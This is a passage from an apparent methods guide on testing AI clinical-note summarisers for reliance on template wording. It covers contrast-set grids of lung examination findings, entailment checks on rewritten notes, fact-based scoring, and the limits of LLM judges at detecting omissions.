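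An LLM judge found that all of the tool's layout changes preserved the meaning, but only 74% of its word-level changes did. Tran used six sample inputs, including "What is the capital of France", so these figures may not hold for clinical notes. In clinical notes, even a routine change such as expanding an abbreviation can be dangerous. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, so software that expands it wrongly changes the diagnosis or the drug. A tester can use software to add spacing and typing errors but should write the clinical changes by hand.

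With CheckList's fill-in sentences, the tester writes "except for {finding} at the {side} base" once, and software fills in three findings and two sides to make six cases. These cases are weaker evidence than six cases from different templates because they all test the same template.

Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Edits to sentence-parsing data, which has more complex answers, took 15 minutes each. Clinical cases may well take longer, because somebody has to check that each edit fits the rest of the note.

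### A worked example

For example, a tester might take a note about a patient who has a cough and fever and is waiting for a chest X-ray, then write four versions of the lung examination and leave the rest of it unchanged.

| | Expected finding | Unexpected finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | **A.** "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally. No wheezes or rhonchi." | **B.** "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally except for crackles at the left base. No wheezes or rhonchi." |
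| **Unfamiliar wording** | **C.** "Both lungs sounded normal through the stethoscope. I heard neither wheezing nor rhonchi." | **D.** "Both lungs sounded normal through the stethoscope except for crackles at the left base. I heard neither wheezing nor rhonchi." |

Crackles are short popping sounds that can be a sign of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. The summaries of A and C must report normal lung sounds. The summaries of B and D must report crackles at the left base, including both the side and the position.

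Comparing A with C, or B with D, is an invariance test, while comparing A with B, or C with D, is a content-change test. The same seven words turn A into B and C into D, so if a tool reports the crackles in D but not in B, the omission can't be due to a failure to recognise the word "crackles".

| Summaries that fail | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| B only | The standard wording overrides the typed exception, which is template reliance |
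| C and D | The tool needs the familiar wording to pick up the examination, which is also template reliance |
| B and D | The tool misses the abnormal finding however the note is worded, so the template is probably not the cause |
| A and C | The tool leaves out normal findings or invents abnormal ones |
| A and B | The tool may skip template text altogether |
| A only | The tool may delete unedited template text before summarising, as TRACE would |
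| C only | The tool doesn't recognise a normal result in unfamiliar wording |
| D only | The tool can handle an unusual finding or unusual wording, but not both together |
| All four | The tool may leave out lung examinations, or its prompt may exclude them |
| None | This example has not exposed a fault |

The tester should also record how each summary fails. If the summary of B says "lungs clear", the tool has reported the standard finding in place of the real one. If the summary doesn't mention the lungs, the tool may only have dropped the finding while shortening the text.

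One run of one grid is weak evidence, so the tester should run each version several times and build similar grids for other templates and findings. The tester should also search the hospital's notes for the wording of C and D. If many clinicians already write "sounded normal through the stethoscope", that wording isn't unfamiliar. The lung sentences should be part of a full examination, since a typed exception may be easier to miss among a dozen normal findings.

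### Negation, timing, side and retraction

The same grid can test other details that a summary often has to preserve. Each sentence below replaces the lung finding, once in the hospital's standard examination text and once in reworded text.

| Detail | Sentence in the note | What the summary must convey |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I expected crackles at the left base, but there were none." | No crackles |
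| Timing | "The crackles heard at the left base yesterday have gone." | No crackles now |
| Laterality (side) | "Crackles at the right base." | The right side |
| Retraction | "Crackles at the left base. Correction: right base." | The right side only |
| Certainty | "Possible crackles at the left base." | That the finding is uncertain |

The negation sentence copies a pattern that older software often misread. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment products, which failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". They failed between 37% and 42% of the time when an opinion had changed, as in "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it". The tests are a good source of patterns to try, but they date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't predict how current summarisers will perform.

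For laterality, the two notes should differ by one word, "left" or "right". For the retraction, the tester needs a matching note without the correction, to check that the tool reports the left side when nobody has withdrawn it. A test for a scribe would use speech, such as "crackles at the left base, sorry, the right", which is the kind of correction behind the thumb-splint error. In a written record, the correction may come in a later note, so the tester should place it both in the next sentence and further away.

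Changes in certainty are worth adding because Paschali and colleagues found them to be a weak point. GPT-5-mini missed 24 of the 46 changes involving the word "suspicious". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, and its tasks include handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients.

A note can also contradict itself, with template text that is wrong for the patient and another line that is correct. These cases belong in a separate group. The best summary would point out the conflict, but one that repeats either statement is still faithful to part of the note.

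### Having clinicians check the variants

Clinicians should review the variants before anyone runs the tool, so that its answers can't influence the review. They could use a rule from the annotation guide in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which was written for labelling edits to discharge summaries. An edit is clinical if it changes the account of the patient's past or current condition, and non-clinical if it changes only the format, organisation or style. Under that rule, changing "recent headache" to "headache since 5 days ago" is clinical because it makes the account more specific, while turning a paragraph into a bulleted list is non-clinical.

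The two notes in an invariance test should differ only by non-clinical edits. In a content-change test, they should differ by exactly one clinical edit. Paschali and colleagues' heavier settings, which made up to 16 substitutions in one report, would break the one-edit rule. A single reading by one clinician may not prove that a rewrite has kept its meaning, but it will catch obvious mistakes.

Reviewers should also read the finished note and say whether a colleague could plausibly have written it. A radiologist reviewed Paschali and colleagues' dictionary of 247 terms, but software then inserted the replacements. Exchanging "embolus" (a clot that has travelled through the blood) for "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) can produce a sentence that makes no sense, even though both terms are common. The researchers included some implausible swaps on purpose, to see how models behave at the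 extremes. A hospital testing for template reliance should leave such swaps out, because a model that "corrects" a nonsensical sentence may not be relying on a template.

As a last check, a clinician who hasn't seen the grid can read one version and write down the lung finding. If they get D wrong, the problem is probably the text.

### Keeping a hidden portion

The tester should withhold part of the set, perhaps a third, from the vendor and from any staff who adjust the tool's prompt. If the tool fails on B and the vendor fixes it, the new version might handle typed exceptions in general or just have a special rule for crackles. The tester would need a withheld case with a different template and finding to tell which, because either version could pass B.

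All four versions in a grid have to stay together, because a vendor that has seen A, B and C can easily work out D. Hiding every grid built from a particular template is safer still, because the retest then includes standard wording the vendor has not practised on.

Publishing test material saves other testers work but also lets vendors train on it, as they could with the dictionary and code that Paschali and colleagues released. Hidden cases can also leak during the test if the product runs on the vendor's servers. The hospital should therefore get the vendor to agree not to keep the test notes or train on them, and should replace some of the hidden cases after each retest.

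### Are constructed cases too unrealistic?

The main objection to a challenge test set is that its examples are invented. If a tool fails only on notes that no clinician would write, the failure does not matter in practice. Paschali and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic edits may not capture the variety of real reports.

The test diagnoses a fault and does not estimate its frequency. If a tool repeatedly writes "lungs clear" for B and reports the crackles for D, the surrounding wording caused the error, because nothing else differed. That conclusion holds however rare notes like B are. If a tool fails on 20% of the grids, that does not mean that 20% of its summaries contain errors, because the tester chose cases that were likely to cause trouble. A perfect score does not show that the tool is safe, either. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive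 power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none.

This reply works only if notes like B occur, and there is good reason to think they do. *Variability in documentation of neurological and psychiatric examinations among emergency department patients* describes an Epic template with a checkbox for "cranial nerves intact" and a free-text field for the same part of the examination, so a clinician can easily tick the standard phrase and type an exception. The tester can also start from real notes with identifying details removed and change only the sentences under test, so that the surrounding text stays authentic.

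A hospital that wants to know how often the fault affects its patients needs other data. It could use the gaps in TRACE's matches to count how often clinicians type exceptions into standard text, then compare a random sample of those notes with the tool's summaries of them.

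## How can a tester know that a rewritten note still means the same?

An invariance test works only if the rewritten note contains the same clinical facts as the original. Suppose a tester asks a language model to reword "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally except for crackles at the left base" and gets "Both lungs sounded normal apart from some crackles". The summarisation tool then mentions the left base only in its summary of the original. The tool has made no mistake, because the rewrite left out the location of the crackles, but the tester could wrongly conclude that it relies on template phrasing.

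Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed that bad rewrites can make a model look weaker than it is. They studied two programs that replace words with synonyms until a model misjudges whether a review is positive. The designers meant both programs to preserve meaning, but one turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the rewrites kept the meaning. The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' pass mark of 4. When the researchers made one program's rules stricter, its success rate at fooling models fell from over 80% to under 20%. Stricter rules also leave fewer words to swap, so bad rewrites may not explain the whole drop.

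### Why a similarity score is not enough

The quickest check is a similarity score. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two lists. For embeddings *a* and *b*, the usual score is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Texts about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* gives the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which may score highly because they share three of their four words. "Her chest hurts" is a fair rewrite of the first sentence but shares only one word with it.

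*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 from three embedding models for a similar pair, "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour".

*PSF-Med* examined 100 pairs of chest X-ray questions and found that pairs scoring below 0.85 often differed in meaning. A tester could therefore discard rewrites with low scores, but can't accept a rewrite just because its score is high. *PSF-Med* also used software to look for mismatched phrases, such as "rule out" in one question and "evidence of" in the other.

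Similarity scores can also miss a lost hedge, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". In *Possible or Definite?*, three language models wrote handover summaries and patient-friendly versions of 1,200 clinical documents. With basic instructions, they kept the original degree of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings they retained. But BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, was between 82% and 85% for these outputs. Adding an instruction to preserve hedges raised the share of findings with the right certainty by 7 to 19 points and BERTScore by about 2.

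### Checking entailment in both directions

A better check is to ask whether each version follows from the other. This is the natural language inference task from McCoy and colleagues' experiments, applied once in each direction. The table shows how it would work for "Crackles at the left base".

| Rewrite | Does the rewrite follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the rewrite? | Result |
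|---|---|---|---|
| "Crackles at the base of the left lung" | Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| "Crackles in the left lung" | Yes | No | Position lost |
| "Crackles at the left base due to pneumonia" | No | Yes | Cause added |
| "No crackles at the left base" | No | No | Finding reversed |

A tester who checked only the first direction would accept "Crackles in the left lung", because everything in it is true.

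*PSF-Med* uses a version of this check for questions. An LLM judge kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" fail that test because a model can consistently answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A second judge from another company agreed with the first on 458 of 500 pairs, though they could both make the same mistake.

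### The semantic-stability study

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, published in May 2026, combines entailment checks with human review. The researchers wanted to know how often medical models change their answers when only the wording of a question changes. They built their test set in five steps:

1. They took 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 each from two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA.
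2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways, leaving the answer options alone. The rewrites included expanding or shortening abbreviations, swapping clinical and everyday terms, reordering the sentence, making active sentences passive, and reframing the question. The prompt forbade changes to details such as negation, timing, side, severity and dose.
3. Three inference models checked the 2,000 rewrites in both directions. A rewrite passed if at least two of the models put the probability of entailment at 0.85 or more each way, with a low probability of contradiction. This left 1,776.
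4. Two LLM judges and a clinician, who could not see the judges' decisions, reviewed these. The judges rejected 23.
5. The clinician reconsidered those 23 and reinstated eight, so 1,761 rewrites remained.

The entailment check removed 224 rewrites, and the later reviews removed only 15 more, so the clinician judged nearly all the rewrites that passed the check to be sound. But the clinician didn't review the 224, so we don't know how many of those were sound too. If the check tended to discard good rewrites that looked very different from the original, the remaining test would be too easy.

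All three inference models were trained on data that included MNLI, so they may themselves judge by shared words, as McCoy and colleagues' models did. They are newer than most of those models and may do better, but a tester should try some reversed and conditional sentences on a checker before trusting it.

The study defines three measures. Let *V(p)* be the approved rewrites of question *p*, *M* the model's answer, and *C* the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of rewrites that change the answer:

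$$\mathrm{MVS}(p)=\frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p'\in V(p)}\mathbf{1}[M(p)\neq M(p')]$$

Confidence variation is the average change in that probability, whether or not the answer changes:

$$\Delta C(p)=\frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p'\in V(p)}|C(p)-C(p')|$$

The study reports worst-case instability (WCI), the percentage of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and wrong in at least one other. The table shows the range across 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

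| Measure | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| MVS | 0.07–0.16 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Confidence variation | 0.04–0.07 | 0.04–0.09 |
| WCI | 18%–34% | 15%–37% |

WCI is much higher than MVS because each question had about nine approved rewrites, and one failure among them is enough for the question to count towards WCI. WCI would probably rise with more rewrites, so a hospital should compare two products only on the same set of rewrites.

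Stability is also different from accuracy, because a model that gets every wording of a question wrong scores 0, the best possible WCI. The lowest observed WCI, 15%, belonged to a version of Qwen 2.5 that answered only 29% of the original MedQA questions correctly. Guessing among five options would give 20%.

Medical models were not consistently more or less stable than similar general ones. In 14 comparisons, only one difference in MVS was statistically significant, and there the medical model was less stable. That result could easily be chance.

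Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones tended to change the most answers. Shortening or expanding abbreviations and making active sentences passive changed fewer. The passive-voice result comes closest to testing grammar alone on clinical text, and it suggests that grammar has a small effect. Reframing is also the most likely to alter a question's meaning, so some of its effect may come from differences in meaning that the reviewers missed.

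Some of the instability arose because the researchers compressed the models to save memory. When they re-ran eight of the larger models uncompressed, the results usually changed little, but Llama 3.1's MVS on DiagnosisQA fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

These results come from small models that answered exam questions without writing out any reasoning, so they are weak evidence about summarisers. The checking method is easier to apply to clinical summaries.

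### What models lose when they rewrite whole notes

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* shows how much can go wrong when models rephrase longer texts. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrased 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records. They rewrote each note once as a whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

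In the standard prompt, the researchers asked for a "diverse paraphrase" in high-quality clinical English. They also tried five other styles: rearranged sentences, minimal changes, formal clinical language, substantial revision and simpler English. By their similarity measures, the standard prompt changed the notes about as much as the prompt for substantial revision did.

Software then compared the medical concepts in the original and rephrased notes. The table shows the types most often dropped and added.

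| Dropped | Share of omissions | Added | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body spaces and junctions | 12.2% | Natural phenomena or processes | 16.5% |
| Mental processes | 11.8% | Clinical attributes | 13.2% |
| Medical devices | 11.6% | Other phenomena or processes | 9.8% |
| Genes or genomes | 11.2% | Drugs and similar substances | 9.5% |
| Cell components | 8.8% | Organ or tissue functions | 8.2% |

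These percentages are shares of the errors in the most affected categories, so the models did not drop 11.6% of all medical devices. The figure for genes is surprising because ordinary hospital notes seldom discuss genes. The software may have mistaken some abbreviations for gene names and then counted an omission when a model spelled them out.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the original and the rephrased notes. Predictions of death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and billing group were about as good with either. But when the classifiers assigned diagnosis codes from a list of nearly 8,000, rephrasing whole notes lowered the F1 score by 0.04 to 0.10, from 0.56. Rephrasing in chunks removed most of that loss. A rewrite can therefore keep enough information to predict readmission but lose detail a tester wants to find in the summary.

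A smaller check measured the loss directly by having Gemini 2.5 split 25 notes and their rewrites into single facts, then check whether each version entailed the other's facts. About 90% of the facts in Llama's whole-note rewrites had support in the originals, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the original facts. For the five longest notes, they kept 31%. Rewriting in chunks raised that to 79%, but the share of supported facts fell from 90% to 87%, partly because the model guessed at context that was in another chunk. Mistral kept 81% of the facts overall. The sample is tiny and the models are old, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

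Some of the errors would invalidate an invariance test. One rewrite called a current smoker a former smoker, and another reported a patient's blood pressure of 142 as a breathing rate. If a summary repeated either error, a tester without a fact list would blame the summariser.

### A procedure for checking rewrites

These findings suggest the following procedure for a hospital:

1. Write the list of facts before rewriting anything. For each finding, record whether it is present or absent, its side, timing and certainty, and who reported it. Include devices such as catheters and pacemakers, because models often drop them.
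2. Rewrite only the passage under test, but give the model the whole note for context. Always start from the original. When models repeatedly rephrased their own MIMIC rewrites, diagnosis coding grew steadily worse.
3. Use at least two rewriting models, as Liu and colleagues did in the eye-care pilot.
4. Check entailment in both directions, one fact at a time. An average over the whole note could hide the loss of the one fact that matters.
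5. Have a clinician check every high-risk fact, such as an allergy, a dose, a side or a negated finding. An LLM judge is not enough, because Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that such judges were little better than chance at spotting omissions in clinical notes.
6. Have the clinician read a sample of the rejected rewrites too, and record how many of each type the checks removed.

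Testers should ask reviewers whether the rewritten note still means the same as the original, rather than how similar the two are. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

The tester also needs a light rewrite as a control, in which the same model makes a few small edits to the passage but keeps its structure and most of its standard wording. The "minimal changes" prompt from the MIMIC study is a good basis, but the tester should remove its request for conciseness, which could lead the model to cut facts.

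The tester then runs the original, the light rewrite and the full rewrite through the summariser several times each. If a fact appears in only some summaries of the original, the tool is unstable whatever the wording. If the fact disappears after both rewrites, the tool may be sensitive to almost any edit, or the rewriting model may have introduced a problem that the checks missed. If it disappears only after the full rewrite, and the tester has used the fact list to confirm that it is still in the note, the unfamiliar wording is the likely cause.

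### Wording that carries clinical meaning

Some phrases have no exact equivalent. "Possible pneumonia", "suspicious for pneumonia" and "cannot exclude pneumonia" all express doubt, but doctors may not agree on how much. *Possible or Definite?* classes "suspicious for" as "probable" in one cue list and as "possible" in the other.

Language models often change how certain a statement is when they paraphrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. An LLM judge found a change in certainty in 24% to 38% of the paraphrases, depending on the model. Four of the five models increased certainty more often than they reduced it, and larger models were not consistently better. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased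 the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

When the models worked on the full findings sections of reports, the judge found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences, but the researchers had not validated that version of the measure against human readers. In a separate check of the sentence-level measure, human raters also disagreed about certainty, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent changes may therefore be differences in how readers interpret a phrase.

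For an invariance test, it is safest to copy the hedge word for word and change only the text around it. A separate content-change test can check whether the summariser preserves doubt. If the tester has to reword a hedge, several clinicians should first rate the certainty of each version without seeing the other, and the results should be kept separate from the rest of the test.

Replacing "denies" can also change a note's meaning. *Possible or Definite?* treats the word, like "no", as a sign that something is certainly absent. That is reasonable for chest pain, which only the patient can feel. But "denies alcohol use" records what the patient said, while "does not drink" states it as a fact, and a doctor who doubts the patient may choose the first wording on purpose. If a tester swaps these phrases and the summary changes to match, that change is correct.

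## How should the summaries be scored?

Once clinicians have approved the rewritten notes, the tester runs every version through the tool and checks whether the summaries contain the right facts. The scoring method needs as much care as the notes, because some methods are themselves sensitive to wording.

### Why word overlap is a poor measure

ROUGE-2, the score used in the news-summary test, counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally except for crackles at the left base", which has 11 such sequences. A summary with "right" in place of "left" shares nine of them and scores 82%, although it puts the crackles in the wrong lung. "Normal breath sounds apart from crackles at the bottom of the left lung" is correct but shares only three and scores 27%.

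Scoring summaries by how closely their wording matches a reference summary would favour notes written in the hospital's standard phrases if the reference uses those phrases too. A tool often reuses the wording of its source, so its summaries of these notes would score higher than its summaries of the reworded notes, even if both contained exactly the same facts.

*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) tested scoring methods on clinical notes. A language model rewrote the notes in three ways: with the same meaning, with minor changes to the content, and with significant changes to the meaning. A good score should fall as the changes become more serious. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.05 for ROUGE-2, 0.30 for BLEU (another word-overlap score) and 0.43 for BERTScore. The best LLM judge reached 0.999, but ordering three such different versions is easy and doesn't show that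 a judge would notice one missing fact. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), reports that some LLM judges agreed with experts less than BERTScore did on clinical summaries.

Comparing medical concepts instead of word sequences works better, at least for ranking whole systems. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), a score based on shared keywords and concepts ranked 21 competition entries in nearly the same order as an LLM judge's faithfulness ratings did (correlation 0.91). But a wording test compares individual notes, and according to the paper, the two measures may agree less well at that level.

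### Three scores based on facts

The fact list that the tester wrote before rewording the notes is a better basis for scoring. For each fact that belongs in the summary, a grader records whether the summary states it correctly, states it wrongly or leaves it out. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the summary states fact $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For $N$ required facts,

$$\text{Fact recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

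The wording gap compares the same facts in the two wordings:

$$\text{Wording gap}=\text{Fact recall}_{\text{familiar}}-\text{Fact recall}_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

For $K$ content-change pairs, let $c_k$ be 1 if the summary of the changed note reflects the changed fact in pair $k$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Missed-change rate}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-c_k)$$

In an invented example, a tester has four notes, each with five required facts and written in both familiar and unfamiliar wording. The tester also copies each familiar version and changes one fact in the copy.

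| Note | Facts correct, familiar wording | Facts correct, unfamiliar wording | Summary reflects the changed fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | No |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Total | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 4 |

Fact recall is 0.90 on familiar wording and 0.75 on unfamiliar wording, so the wording gap is 0.15. The missed-change rate is 1/4, or 0.25.

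The wording gap is a net figure, so the tester should report losses and gains separately. Suppose rewording note 2 removed two facts from the summary and added one new one. Across all four notes, the tool then lost four facts and gained one, so the gap is (4 − 1)/20 = 0.15.

To find out whether familiar wording caused the miss in note 3, the tester should make the same changes to the unfamiliar versions, as in the comparison of notes B and D.

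Fact recall does not penalise invented statements or excessive length, so a tool that copied out the whole note would score 1. The tester therefore also needs to count unsupported statements and record the length of each summary. Checking only the accuracy of what a summary states does not penalise omissions. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) compared three lengths of summary. An LLM judge rated the shortest summaries the most factual, but models trained to predict heart failure did worst with them.

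Some facts also matter more than others. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes models that covered most low-stakes items on a checklist but omitted warnings about emergencies or unsafe treatments. It recommends capping the whole score when a safety-critical item is missing. The tester should grade importance in advance against a written rubric. In Fox and colleagues' study of LLM judges, two models grading importance without a rubric barely agreed (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a rubric, agreement was 0.66, although the models and the items also differed.

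### LLM judges and missing facts

A hospital that can't pay clinicians to check thousands of facts may use an LLM judge instead. The simplest approach is to give the judge the source and the summary and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. The study by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows that this works fairly well for false statements but hardly at all for omissions.

The team built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the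 clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a hospital has no clean copy for comparison. On single notes, the two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% and 42% of them, but also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Rewording the prompt or optimising it with software didn't produce a usable judge. Letting one design reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Fox and colleagues say omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text for the judge to point to.

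Dividing the task partly restored detection. A model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checked whether each one was in the note. On pairs held back for a final test, this raised paired discrimination on omissions to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the eight designs. A fuller version, which also graded each fact's severity and flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. When given a single long prompt to both list and check the facts, the judge caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

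Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When a judge received the list but still gave one overall score, paired discrimination rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. The result is encouraging for a wording test, where the tester already has a list that clinicians have reviewed and the judge only has to check each fact. But the study didn't test short lists written by people, so clinicians should still check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

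An average score can hide a single missing fact. In the same study, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. The team caught 7.6% of the omissions when they averaged the verdicts, and 20.6% when they applied the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts, with the same rate of false alarms. A tester should therefore report the result for the fact under test, such as the crackles, as well as fact recall for the whole note.

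Neither method worked well when a fact was missing from one place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The rule about critical facts caught none of 57 such omissions. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look. The tester has to decide in advance whether a fact counts as included if it appears anywhere in the summary or only if it appears in the right section.

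These error rates come from planted errors and don't apply to real products. On 261 notes from the three-scribe census, the false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the critical-fact rule and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of those alarms may have been real omissions, because nobody had shown that the notes treated as clean were complete.

The weakness on omissions doesn't seem to be limited to this benchmark. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. On the dataset where clinicians had marked the omissions directly, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.56 at separating complete from incomplete answers, where 0.5 is chance. When given worked examples, the models flagged more answers but were no better at telling the two kinds apart. When a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer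 was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. A judge's overall verdict can therefore be right by accident, which is another reason to ask about each fact.

### Omission detectors and fact checkers

In routine monitoring nobody writes a fact list for each patient, so software has to work out which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a model that predicts which sentences in the notes a clinician would reflect in the discharge summary. For a new AI-written summary, this model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100.

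For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed ten omissions flagged by the detector. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250, and both confirmed 71. For a system in which a language model did the ranking, the counts were 83 and 17 of 250. These figures measure how many flagged omissions were real, but not how many omissions the detector missed.

OmitEHR would be a poor scorer for a wording test. It removes template text before ranking sentences, so it can't detect when a summary omits a fact recorded only in that text. Its ranking may also depend on wording. A simple model that used only the words in each sentence scored 0.77 at identifying important sentences, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.83 for the best version of OmitEHR.

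Record-based fact checkers work in the other direction, checking each statement in the summary against the patient's record. In their census paper, Fox and colleagues cite a checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital-course summaries. A tester could use one to count unsupported statements, but it would not find omissions. It might also accept "former smoker" because an old note supports it, even though the latest note records a relapse.

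### Clinicians' ratings and the review standard

Researchers usually check automatic scores against clinicians' judgements, which are often made on a rating scale. One of the best known scales, PDQI-9, has nine questions about the quality of a note. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* that such scales were designed for notes written by people. They also found that many evaluations used a single rater or didn't report how well raters agreed.

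Agreement between raters can be very low. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice with PDQI-9, and the correlation between raters was only 0.07. In another study they cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Clinicians may agree more often when asked narrower questions. In Lin and colleagues' study, two clinicians decided whether a summary directly included, indirectly reflected or left out each of 300 sentences. They agreed on 81% of the sentences, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.65. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result supports asking clinicians about one fact at a time.

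Graders also need to be equally strict. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 suspected errors from 115 notes in their census and had the same model review them under two instructions, with the same evidence and settings. The strict instruction was to reject any suspected error that the model could defensibly refute. The lenient one was to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable.

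| Instruction | Suspected errors verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review accepted everything the strict one had, and more. Switching to another company's model with the strict instruction had a smaller effect, raising the share of verified errors to 17.8%. Neither instruction gives the true error rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error.

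If a strict grader assessed the summaries of familiar notes and a lenient one assessed the rest, the difference between the graders could easily be larger than any effect of wording. Each grader should therefore assess both kinds in random order, under the same written instruction and without being told which version of the note a summary came from. It helps to show graders only the summary and the fact list, since the note would reveal its version. Some summaries will still reveal the version by repeating an unusual phrase. The tester can also have a sample regraded under a more lenient instruction to see whether the score gap between versions depends on how strict the grading is.

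### Does an LLM judge favour familiar wording?

Even under a single scoring standard, a grader may recognise facts more easily in familiar wording. In an invented example, a tool states 90% of the facts correctly whether the note uses standard or unusual phrases, and its summaries copy the note's style. The grader recognises 98% of the correct facts in standard phrases but only 90% in unusual ones. Measured fact recall would be 0.88 for standard phrases and 0.81 for unusual ones, and the gap of 0.07 would come entirely from the grader.

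Some evidence suggests that judges prefer text they find predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), most models gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity (text whose words the model could easily predict), whoever had written it. Later studies suggest that this explains only part of judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared similarly predictable texts and found that judges still favoured their own output. Among the most predictable texts, this preference measured 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions (1 means no preference). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a weak link between perplexity and preference.

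*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models as judges of news and wiki summaries. Most of them preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two shared few words. The models may have been biased towards a familiar style, or the AI summaries may have been better. The study had no separate measure of quality, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. None of these studies measured how much wording affects a judge that checks a single clinical fact, so a hospital has to test its own judge.

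The tester can check the judge in the same way as the summariser. The tester writes short summaries that state a known fact in standard wording, then makes two copies of each, one that rewords the fact and one that changes the fact but keeps the wording around it. The judge should mark the fact as correct in the original and the reworded copy, and as wrong in the changed copy. *SLS-Bench* (2026) describes a similar check for summaries of computer failures. Its judge gave an average score of 0.99 to reworded reference summaries and 0.17 to summaries with the same structure but a different meaning. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates tests of this kind, including tests that change only the layout.

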